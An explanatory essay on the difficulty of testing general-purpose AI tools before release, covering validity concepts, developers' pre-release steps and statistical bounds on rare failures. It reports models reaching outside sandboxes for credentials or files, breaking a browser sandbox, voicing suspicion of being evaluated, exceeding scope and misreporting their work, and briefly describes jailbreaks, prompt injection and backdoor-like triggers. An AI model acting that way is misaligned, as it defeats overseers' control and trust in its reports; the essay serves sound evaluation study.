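# Why General-Purpose AI Tools Are Hard to Evaluate Before Release

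## What general-purpose AI tools are and how they are tested before release

A general-purpose AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is software that will attempt almost any task its user can put into words. People ask it to draft emails, find faults in programs or explain blood tests, though its makers did not build it for any of these tasks in particular. The makers test each new version before they release it, but they can't easily learn from those tests whether the tool's answers will be right, and good enough to act on, in uses that none of the testers thought of.

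Before ChatGPT, the AI that regulators dealt with in hiring, credit and policing was mostly narrow AI, meaning systems built and tested for one defined task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), developers of such systems start with a task and examples with known right answers, then train a model to reproduce those answers, hoping it will do as well on new cases.

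The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Training such a model does not begin with a task that a user would recognise. For a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, the developer hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill them in. The hidden words are the answers, so nobody has to label the text. The model's other abilities, such as translating, writing code or assessing a risk, come from this exercise and from later training that adjusts the result.

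This changes who can put AI to a new use, and how fast. A narrow system needs labelled data and specialist engineers, so organisations build few of them and outsiders have some chance of keeping up. With a general-purpose model, as Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, observe, each new application costs only the writing of a prompt, the instruction that a user types. (Theirs is a preprint about policing, not yet peer reviewed.)

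A general-purpose AI tool is a product that combines a general-purpose model with an interface, standing instructions, connected software and safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations can apply to use it. When Fable's safeguards block a request, such as one to write an exploit, the user gets a reply from a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing only the model that Fable and Mythos share would not cover these replies.

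Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, argue for testing whole systems. For example, a good score for the model that recognises objects during parking does not make a self-driving car safe, because the car also has to steer. Relins and Birks prefer to look at the model, because its open-ended scope and fluent rationalising carry over into every product that uses it, even those whose packaging makes them look narrow. Both points seem right. A police force that buys a "statement summariser" may well have bought a chatbot under another name, but it still needs to know what the supplier's additions do.

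### Testing a narrow system

The face matcher, for example, compares two photographs and answers "same person" or "different people". The developer gathers several thousand pairs for which it knows the correct answer, trains the system on most of them and holds back 1,000. Because the system was not trained on the held-back pairs, its score on them gives a fair idea of how it will do on new photographs of the same kind. In this example, half of the held-back pairs show one person and half show two, and 800 pairs come from group A and 200 from group B. The figures below are invented.

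| | Pairs | Two people taken for one | One person taken for two | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 14 of 400 | 10 of 400 | 24 | 3% |
| Group B | 200 | 20 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 26 | 13% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 34 of 500 | 16 of 500 | 50 | 5% |

An overall error rate of 5% might satisfy a buyer, but the breakdown by group should not. The system errs more than four times as often on group B as on group A. The gap is widest for false matches, where the system mistakes two strangers for the same person in 20% of pairs from group B and 3.5% from group A. A false match can lead the police to stop the wrong person, so the type of error matters as well as the number. The developer can add photographs of people from group B, retrain the system and count the errors again.

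Wang and colleagues explain why a test like this works. The target is obvious because the developer trained the system to do the same task that the tester measures. The tester can also limit the inputs, since nobody will use a face matcher for unrelated tasks such as legal advice, and a second tester with the same 1,000 pairs will count the same 50 errors. None of this guarantees a safe system, and Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, but critics could measure those failures and use the numbers in their arguments.

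### Trying the same test on a chatbot

A police officer might paste a four-page witness statement into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The force might want to test this use the way the developer tested the face matcher.

Even defining the task is difficult. A detective looking for leads wants every name and place in a witness's account, while a prosecutor wants to know how sure the witness was. An officer who asks the tool to "summarise this" could need either kind of summary and may not say which.

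Next, the force needs correct answers to test against. Each pair of photographs had a single correct answer. For the statement, an experienced officer could write a reference summary, but a colleague would write a different one, and both might be good. Relins and Birks point out that one fact can be worded in countless equally valid ways, so the tester can't score the chatbot by counting the differences between its summary and the officer's.

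Errors are also hard to count. Suppose the witness told police that she saw a man leave "around ten, maybe later", and that she didn't have her glasses on. The chatbot writes that she saw a man leave around ten. Nothing in that sentence is false, but how many errors it contains depends on how the reader will use it. Relins and Birks make the general point that an output can mislead as a whole even if no single element of it is wrong.

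Without an agreed count of errors, the force also cannot compare errors across groups. It could change the witness's name, run the statement again and compare the two summaries, but somebody would have to judge whether a slightly cooler tone in one of them matters.

The force can still use parts of the old test. It can test the chatbot on unpublished statements, which serve roughly the same purpose as the held-back photographs. It can also write a scoring sheet for summaries and pay officers to apply it. But the result covers only summaries, and the next officer will ask the same chatbot to decide which reports about children at risk are urgent. Some researchers argue that testing will always lag behind the uses of a tool that has no fixed task.

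### Terms for what a test can establish

"Accurate" is too blunt a word for all this, and several more exact terms help.

Output validity is whether an output is correct, complete and fit for how someone uses it. The summary above might be valid for a detective drawing up a timeline, but it is invalid for a prosecutor, who needs to know about the glasses. Xia and Zhu make a related distinction between verification, which checks a system against written requirements, and validation, which checks it against what its users intend and expect.

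Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. A score of 95% on multiple-choice questions about criminal procedure is weak evidence that a model can summarise a statement, because the model may have recalled the law without reading anything closely.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. A chatbot that does well on tidy, typed witness statements may do badly on scanned handwritten ones. Evaluation awareness, a model's stated or inferred recognition that it is being tested, is a newer threat to external validity. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This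 may be a large improvement, but Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

User competence is a user's ability to give the tool what it needs, tell a good output from a bad one, and act on the output correctly. An officer who has read the whole statement will notice that the summary leaves out the glasses. Overreliance is accepting an output that the user should have rejected or checked, as when an officer pastes in the statement unread, doesn't notice the omission, and passes the summary on to the prosecutor.

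### What a developer does before a major release

Researchers call any test of a model or tool before release a pre-deployment evaluation. For a major release, the developer follows roughly these steps in order: it runs benchmarks, has experts grade outputs, has testers try to break the model, brings in outside evaluators, releases to a limited group, and publishes a report on the results. In practice, the steps overlap. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests.

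GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents most of these steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. When the tasks have agreed right answers, those answers are called the answer key, or ground truth. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks, the Production Benchmarks, to resemble difficult conversations from real use, choosing cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. The score is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow, so it does not measure whether the content is correct. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, and it runs these tests on the model without the finished product's safeguards.

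Two shorter chapters deal with correctness. One is on health and includes a benchmark called HealthBench. The other is on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and includes a test on cases that users had flagged. In OpenAI's table of contents, these chapters begin on page 17 and end by page 20. The next two, on alignment (whether the model does what people intend) and on how well humans can monitor its reasoning, take up about fifty pages.

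Many outputs have no answer key, so a specialist or a model grader (a language model that scores another model's outputs) has to read and score them. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert-led testing for Astra, and that in one assessment the model found unknown security flaws and chained them together to break out of a browser's sandbox. That kind of success is fairly easy to recognise.

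Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 was harder to grade than a test with an answer key. Teams worked with the model on research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" that an answer key would not have caught, such as citing literature with only a shallow bearing on the problem.

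In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, for the same reason that the photographs were held back. In a harder version of the test, the attacker reads the model's replies and adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every allowed attempt. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. The defence's success rate against these instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Red-teaming is easier than judging a summary in one respect, because testers can define failure beforehand.

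OpenAI then had outsiders test the model. Gray Swan, which makes red-teaming tools, worked with OpenAI on prompt injection, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research evaluated the model's alignment. Some outside evaluators get much more time and access than others.

OpenAI began the limited release with its own staff. It required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before they could use it, and restricted their use at first. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI announced that outside access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a group of testers, and that wider access for defenders would follow.

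The last item is the system card, a report that the developer publishes alongside a model to explain the tests and the model's limits. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release and had revised it on three dates by the end of September. The revision on 22 September, which bears directly on output validity, corrected Astra's HealthBench scores. OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, so the card had shown incorrect scores for nineteen days.

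### Who sees the results and who decides

The developer sees its own results in full, and outside evaluators see theirs. Everyone else sees only the system card and whatever the evaluators publish. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results, and that no standard governs what evaluators' reports include.

The developer also decides whether to release the tool. OpenAI's public page of safety results describes them as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, without saying what score would have put the model over its threshold for biological risk, though he adds that most of the resulting decisions are good. The law leaves the decision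 with developers. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it. Six American companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator in a document they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, but the document is voluntary.

Developers sometimes decide against a release. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The second fault concerns output validity, since a user who gets a poor account of the work can hardly judge whether to rely on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

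## The argument that a tool without a fixed task cannot be fully tested

OpenAI found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back. But testers find faults only in the kinds of work they think to try. Some researchers argue that more testing can't solve this problem, because it comes from building a tool with no fixed task.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, made a mild version of this argument. They wrote that any evaluation covers only some of the ways a system can do harm, and that failures nobody anticipates go untested by definition. They thought this was clearest for general-purpose systems, whose developers may not yet know who will use them or for what. As a partial remedy, they suggested that developers imagine plausible uses, starting with the riskiest, and walk through the steps a user would take. They did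 not expect this to replace tests of actual use, and they also wanted monitoring after release and quick recourse for people harmed. It is hard to dispute that testing is incomplete, but more recent papers make stronger claims.

### Target, scope and reproducibility

A test like the one for the face matcher has a clear target, a bounded scope and results that a second tester can reproduce. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of general-purpose models lack all three.

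A language model is trained to predict missing words, but its users want to know how well it does other tasks. Evaluators therefore choose a general ability, such as reasoning, and write questions to represent it, usually multiple-choice or yes/no. A police force that wants to use the model on witness statements then has to assume that the ability carries over to that work. Wang and colleagues call the link between measured abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because benchmark questions seldom resemble what people ask these models to do.

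A chatbot has no fixed scope. Its users can type anything, so any set of test questions leaves out nearly all of what they will type.

Reproducibility is the weakest of the three points. Wang and colleagues note that customers adapt a finished model by writing their own instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples), and that the same model can then behave very differently on what looks like the same task. That's true, but two testers who agree on the version, instructions and questions can still get similar scores, especially if they run each question several times to allow for the model's varying answers. They just can't assume that the score holds in somebody else's product.

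### The framing trap

Wang and colleagues also say that anyone who tests a general-purpose model by itself falls into the "framing trap", a term from earlier work by Selbst and others. The trap is judging a technology without considering the people, institutions and routines around it. Testers of general-purpose models can hardly avoid it, because those surroundings change with every use.

Suppose two police forces use the same model, and it again leaves the witness's missing glasses out of a summary. In one force, the officer who interviewed her uses the summary as a reminder, and the omission does no harm. In the other, a supervisor who has never seen the statement uses the summary to decide whether to make an arrest. A test of the model alone would give both forces the same result. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues similarly argue that factual errors may matter more in a tool that gives people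 the news than in one that helps them write fiction, so the same score could be acceptable in one and not in the other.

Wang and colleagues see this as an argument against laws that rely on testing models before release. Their example is S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before public release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They would rather regulate uses and consequences. They accept rules on the model itself only as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They suggest that help with making biological weapons might meet these conditions.

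Despite the framing trap, tests of the model alone can rule out some uses, though they can't show that a use is safe. If skilled testers try hard and still can't get useful help with a pathogen from a model, that is evidence that others won't get it in any setting. Similarly, a model that can't read Welsh will fail on Welsh statements in any police station.

### Correctness, transfer and a pause in policing

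Relins and Birks argue that most of what people now ask these tools to write has no settled standard of correctness. A report can connect true facts with bad reasoning, or give too much weight to one piece of evidence. They see this as a problem of construct validity, because the meaning of "fit for use" changes with the task and the reader.

Proponents of this argument cite a 2025 study by Rein of computer code, where success should be easy to check. Models wrote code that passed automated tests but was often unfit for use. This is good evidence that simple checks miss a lot, but weaker evidence that no standard exists, since whoever judged the code unfit must have had a standard in mind.

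Relins and Birks also argue that findings don't transfer. What one force learns about a face matcher is useful to another, because the task is the same. A study of chatbot summaries of burglary statements says little about how the same chatbot would rank reports about children at risk. Each organisation therefore has to gather its own evidence under operational conditions, and an update to the model may put that evidence out of date. Nor can a force simply hire experts to evaluate the tool, they argue, because experts need criteria, methods and earlier findings to work from, and for general-purpose AI these don't exist yet. (They also doubt that officers who check the outputs can fill the gap, which is a matter for experiments with users.)

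They conclude that police forces should pause operational deployment of general-purpose models. They would end the pause when there are evaluation methods designed for particular policing tasks, and enough findings to show how the models behave in those tasks. An independent body with legal powers would decide when the evidence is sufficient, and Relins and Birks don't put a figure on "sufficient" themselves. The body would need:

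- its own technical experts, and independence from suppliers, the police and the government;
- power to decide which applications forces may use and on what conditions;
- power to order new evaluations when a model changes, and to suspend approvals;
- a duty to publish its methods, findings and reasoning.

No country has such a body in the form they describe, so the pause could be long. Still, they call the standard of evidence "concrete and achievable" and say they are not arguing for rejecting the technology outright.

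Relins and Birks argue against using the tools and testing them at the same time. Once a force depends on a tool, they say, the money spent, the habits of staff and the savings promised to the public all make it hard to withdraw. New uses, meanwhile, require only a prompt, so evaluators who start late will never catch up. This seems plausible, but the argument is more about institutions than measurement, and it has a practical weakness. Relins and Birks themselves observe that much of the uptake in public services comes from staff who adopt the tools on their own. A pause on official deployment might leave that use in place and make it harder to see.

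It is also unclear how forces would gather evidence if they must do so under operational conditions but must not use the tools operationally. A force could get most of the evidence by running a tool on closed cases, or alongside officers on live ones, without letting anyone act on what it writes.

### Predicting from abilities instead of listing tasks

Researchers who draw on psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, accept that nobody can list the tasks in advance but deny that a tester needs the list. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring the underlying abilities that many tasks share. They think a driving test suits a system that only has to drive a car, but a measure of spatial reasoning is more useful if the system also has to navigate a new environment and draw up engineering blueprints, since it should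 also predict performance on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained a large part of the differences in performance.

Their boldest claim is that if a system scored highly on communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, one could "confidently predict" how it would do as a general medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. In 2023 this was a hope, based mostly on what such measures can do for humans. They also warned against trusting the results of human tests given to AI systems. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire has little effect on people's answers, but it can substantially change a language model's.

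In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The researchers wrote scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

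Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2, so the researchers would predict failure and could say why. For their actual predictions, they trained a small statistical program on the demand levels and a rating of how hard each answer was to guess.

When comparing a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training, and 75% when they kept out whole benchmarks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These figures are averages that give more weight to the stronger models. A language model that the researchers trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks and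 slightly worse on new ones, at 79%. The program had a clearer advantage in calibration. On familiar tasks, its estimates of success were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with four for the language model.

This is a real answer to Wang and colleagues, because it replaces a tenuous link between abilities and tasks with a measured one. Zhou and colleagues say their work helps to make AI evaluation "fit for purpose", in a passage quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. But the link weakens on less familiar questions, where a buyer most needs it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to gaps in their data. Their 63 tasks don't cover every combination of demands, and few of the questions were hard enough for the best models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The drop was largest for such reasoning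 models. Better data may or may not fix this.

The method also needs every answer to be marked right or wrong. Once somebody has decided how to mark a summary, the program might predict how often a model will pass. But the program can't decide how summaries should be marked, so it doesn't answer the objection about correctness.

### Sampling real use, and testing in the setting

A tester doesn't need to try every task if a sample of them is good enough, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview every voter. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, see some promise in building tests from records of what people actually ask. Their examples are WildBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, and Clio, Anthropic's method for studying how people use its models. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks take a similar approach.

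A sample like this deals with part of the problem of scope, because it gives some evidence about existing uses in proportion to how common they are. But it can't include uses that begin only when a better model makes them possible. A police force's summaries would also be a tiny fraction of a general sample, so the force would do better to sample its own documents.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues recommend testing tools in the settings where people use them. They concede that nobody can assess every use, so they suggest starting with high-risk fields such as medicine, law, education and finance. They cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Much of the pessimism about testing may therefore come from experience with tests that weren't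 designed to assess how tools work in use.

### A young science or a permanent limit

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues think evaluation is difficult largely because the field is immature. They make a good comparison with thermometers. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and by working out why, scientists improved both the instruments and their idea of what temperature is. Car safety changed in a similar way. The industry first blamed drivers, and people only later measured how well a car protects its occupants in a crash and, in Europe, how it affects pedestrians and cyclists.

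They imagine the same process for AI-written code. A benchmark shows that the code runs, but monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly, so evaluators add a test of whether people can read the code. Rein's finding, which Relins and Birks use to show how little the automated checks prove, could be a first step in this process.

Medicine suggests a different lesson about the pause, because it combines testing before release with learning afterward. Regulators require staged trials before anyone can sell a drug, but doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes the trials didn't cover, and some side effects appear only in wide use. A US reporting system helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Relins and Birks could fairly reply that drugs go through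 trials first, and that police forces are skipping that step.

The comparison is limited because a developer may replace a model within months, while a drug keeps its formula. Temperature is also the same quantity for everyone who measures it, but a good summary for a detective may be a bad one for a prosecutor. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define what to measure in open-ended tools. Relins and Birks cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that evaluations could not "currently" give confident assurance of safety. The two sides agree about the present state of testing and disagree mainly about how much it can improve.

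### Every use and this use

Most of the premises above support only the claim that the tool can't be tested for every use, not the claim that it can't be tested for a particular use. The table considers a force that wants to test one use it has chosen.

| Premise | What follows for all possible uses | What follows for the chosen use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list the uses in advance | Nobody can test them all | Nothing, since the force has named the use |
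| Scores for general abilities are a poor guide to particular tasks | The developer's scores can't replace the missing tests | The force should test the task itself |
| Instructions, software and users change the results | The number of tests multiplies | The force must test its own set-up, and test it again after updates |
| Findings don't transfer between uses | Evidence about one use can't cover another | The force starts with little to build on |
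| Open-ended prose has no settled standard of correctness | No single score can cover all uses | The force can't count errors until it agrees on a standard |

Only the last premise casts doubt on the test itself, and how much doubt depends on the use. If the force wants the tool to pick out the registration number of any vehicle that a witness mentions, it can fix the instruction, accept only statements as input and compare the answers with a key, much as the developer did with the photographs. Anyone can then count the errors, although Relins and Birks would still class this as general-purpose AI and an update to the model could change the results.

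Summaries are harder to test. The force could ask prosecutors to list what a summary must keep, such as times, names and anything that affects how well the witness could see. Two officers could then mark the same summaries separately. If they nearly always agreed about omissions but often disagreed about tone, the force would have a usable test for omissions but not yet for tone. Summaries for one kind of reader have at least part of a standard of correctness, even if summaries in general have none.

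Ranking reports about children at risk is even harder. The right order depends partly on what would have happened if nobody had visited, which the force may never learn. Experienced staff may also disagree about how many needless visits are worth making to avoid missing one case. The objection about correctness keeps most of its strength here, and a mistake could leave a child unprotected.

Relins and Birks write that there is no established methodology for building the evidence, but later that the work is feasible. If the lack of a method were permanent, their proposed pause would be a ban, which they say they don't want. The rest of their paper suggests they mean that nobody has yet tested these tools properly for policing. That can justify waiting, but how long depends on how much harm the mistakes and the delay would do, and on how often officers make the same mistakes without the tool.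 Those harms are very different for uses involving registration numbers and uses involving children at risk, so the argument supports approving each use separately, which their proposed body could do, more than it supports a single pause across all of policing.

Relins and Birks make the strong reply that uses don't stay separate. A supervisor deciding whether to escalate concerns about a child may later rely on a summary that an officer made for convenience. A force that approves a tool for one purpose would therefore have to control where its outputs go or test every summary against the needs of its most demanding potential reader.

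## What a limited number of tests can show about rare failures

A police force that uses a chatbot to pick out vehicle registration numbers from witness statements can at least count the errors. Suppose it tests the chatbot on 3,000 statements, checks every answer against a key and finds no mistakes. The chatbot may still make some, because a test of this size would miss a fault that affects one statement in 10,000 about 74% of the time. But the force can use the result to estimate an upper limit on how common mistakes could be.

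### The 3/n bound

If the tool fails on a fraction p of statements, it gets one statement right with probability 1 − p and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

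If a tool shows no failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety staff use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
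|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

If a tool passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about one in 630.

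The limit is also looser when a tester wants to bound several kinds of failure at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven critical checks for software that reads financial documents, such as whether it has the exact amount and the right currency. One way to make all seven limits hold together is to divide the 5% by seven, which raises each limit from 3/n to about 5/n.

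*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company, applies this reasoning to eight published test suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench could still give one to about 1 prompt in 174. If its true rate were one in 1,000, it would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time. Kaur doesn't conclude that such benchmarks are worthless. If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100, a test of 299 prompts has more than a 95% chance of catching at least one, and seven of the eight suites are at least that big. They are still far too small to detect rare failures reliably.

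Readers can do this calculation only if they know the number of tests. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that even "0%" is ambiguous without those counts, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

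### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers had this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

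Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether developers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

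*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program runs for t hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 3,000 failure-free tests has a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000 without a failure and about a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million. To expect more, the observer needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such records would help much with software, since nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs are.

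The same arithmetic applies to AI, and so does Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a fix can introduce a new fault. They noted that the only way to become confident in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model after finding a fault has the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because retraining can change answers unrelated to the fault.

But chatbots are much quicker to test than flight-control systems. A flight-control system takes in about ten inputs a second in real time, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. Three million test conversations would be expensive but not impossible, and few uses of a chatbot need the reliability of an aircraft. Scoring the conversations is harder, because a chatbot usually has no specification that makes each output right or wrong, as flight software does. Littlewood and Strigini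 (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that even for conventional software, cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so it mattered more whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the scoring.

The 3/n bound assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that the scoring is perfect.

### When test cases are unlike real use

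*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. An owner in a snowy region faces these barely tested conditions on nearly every trip.

The police tool could have a similar gap. Suppose it always fails on statements given through an interpreter, which make up one in 10,000 of the statements the test draws from but one in five at a station near a port. A test of 3,000 statements would have a 74% chance of including none. The force would then report a limit of one failure in 1,000, when the true rate at the port station is 200 times as high.

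Srivastava proves that no statistical method can correct this after testing. If the troublesome inputs make up a fraction ε of the test material and δ of real use, and the tool fails on all of them and on nothing else, m random tests leave an average error of at least (δ/4)(1 − ε)^m for some tools. At the port, this minimum is nearly four percentage points.

The theorem describes the worst case for a tester who can only draw at random from the wrong material. A tester who thinks of interpreters can simply add 300 such statements. For testers who choose their own questions, the minimum error that Srivastava can guarantee is much smaller, on the order of ε instead of δ. To get a strong impossibility result against them as well, he has to assume a trigger protected by cryptography, which is more relevant to sabotage than to ordinary mistakes. (A model that recognises tests could produce the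 same gap without a saboteur.)

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Whether the prompts resemble real attacks is unknown, because Kaur could find no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

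### When test cases are not independent

The force could also reach 3,000 tests by running the tool 100 times on each of 30 statements. If the tool does the same thing every time it runs on a given statement, the force has in effect run only 30 tests, and its upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Benchmarks usually have a milder form of this problem, because their writers produce many questions from one template or one source text. It affects error bars, the range around a score that chance in the selection of questions could explain. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% error bar is roughly

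p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that gets 95% on 1,000 questions therefore has an error bar of about 1.4 points either way, so a rival's 96% may be luck. (The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because the error bar shrinks to nothing. That is when testers need 3/n.)

Now suppose the 1,000 questions come in 40 groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the error bar grows to about 2.5 points.

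Several answers to the same question form a group too. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. Claude 2 answered each of 328 prompts five times, and four of the prompts produced at least one answer judged harmful. The rate per prompt was therefore 1.2%, with an error bar from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per answer would be closer to what users experience, but the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its answers.

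Asking each question only once also has a drawback, because a single answer may differ from the one the model usually gives. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how much refusals vary between runs, found that a single answer from the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between new questions and repeats.

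Red-teamers can also easily overcount their trials. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each to the previous reply, Kaur would count that as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert or a new random seed.

### When the scoring is imperfect

Few developers can pay people to read 100,000 outputs, so they often use a model to grade them. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a failure, and the grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs.

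| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

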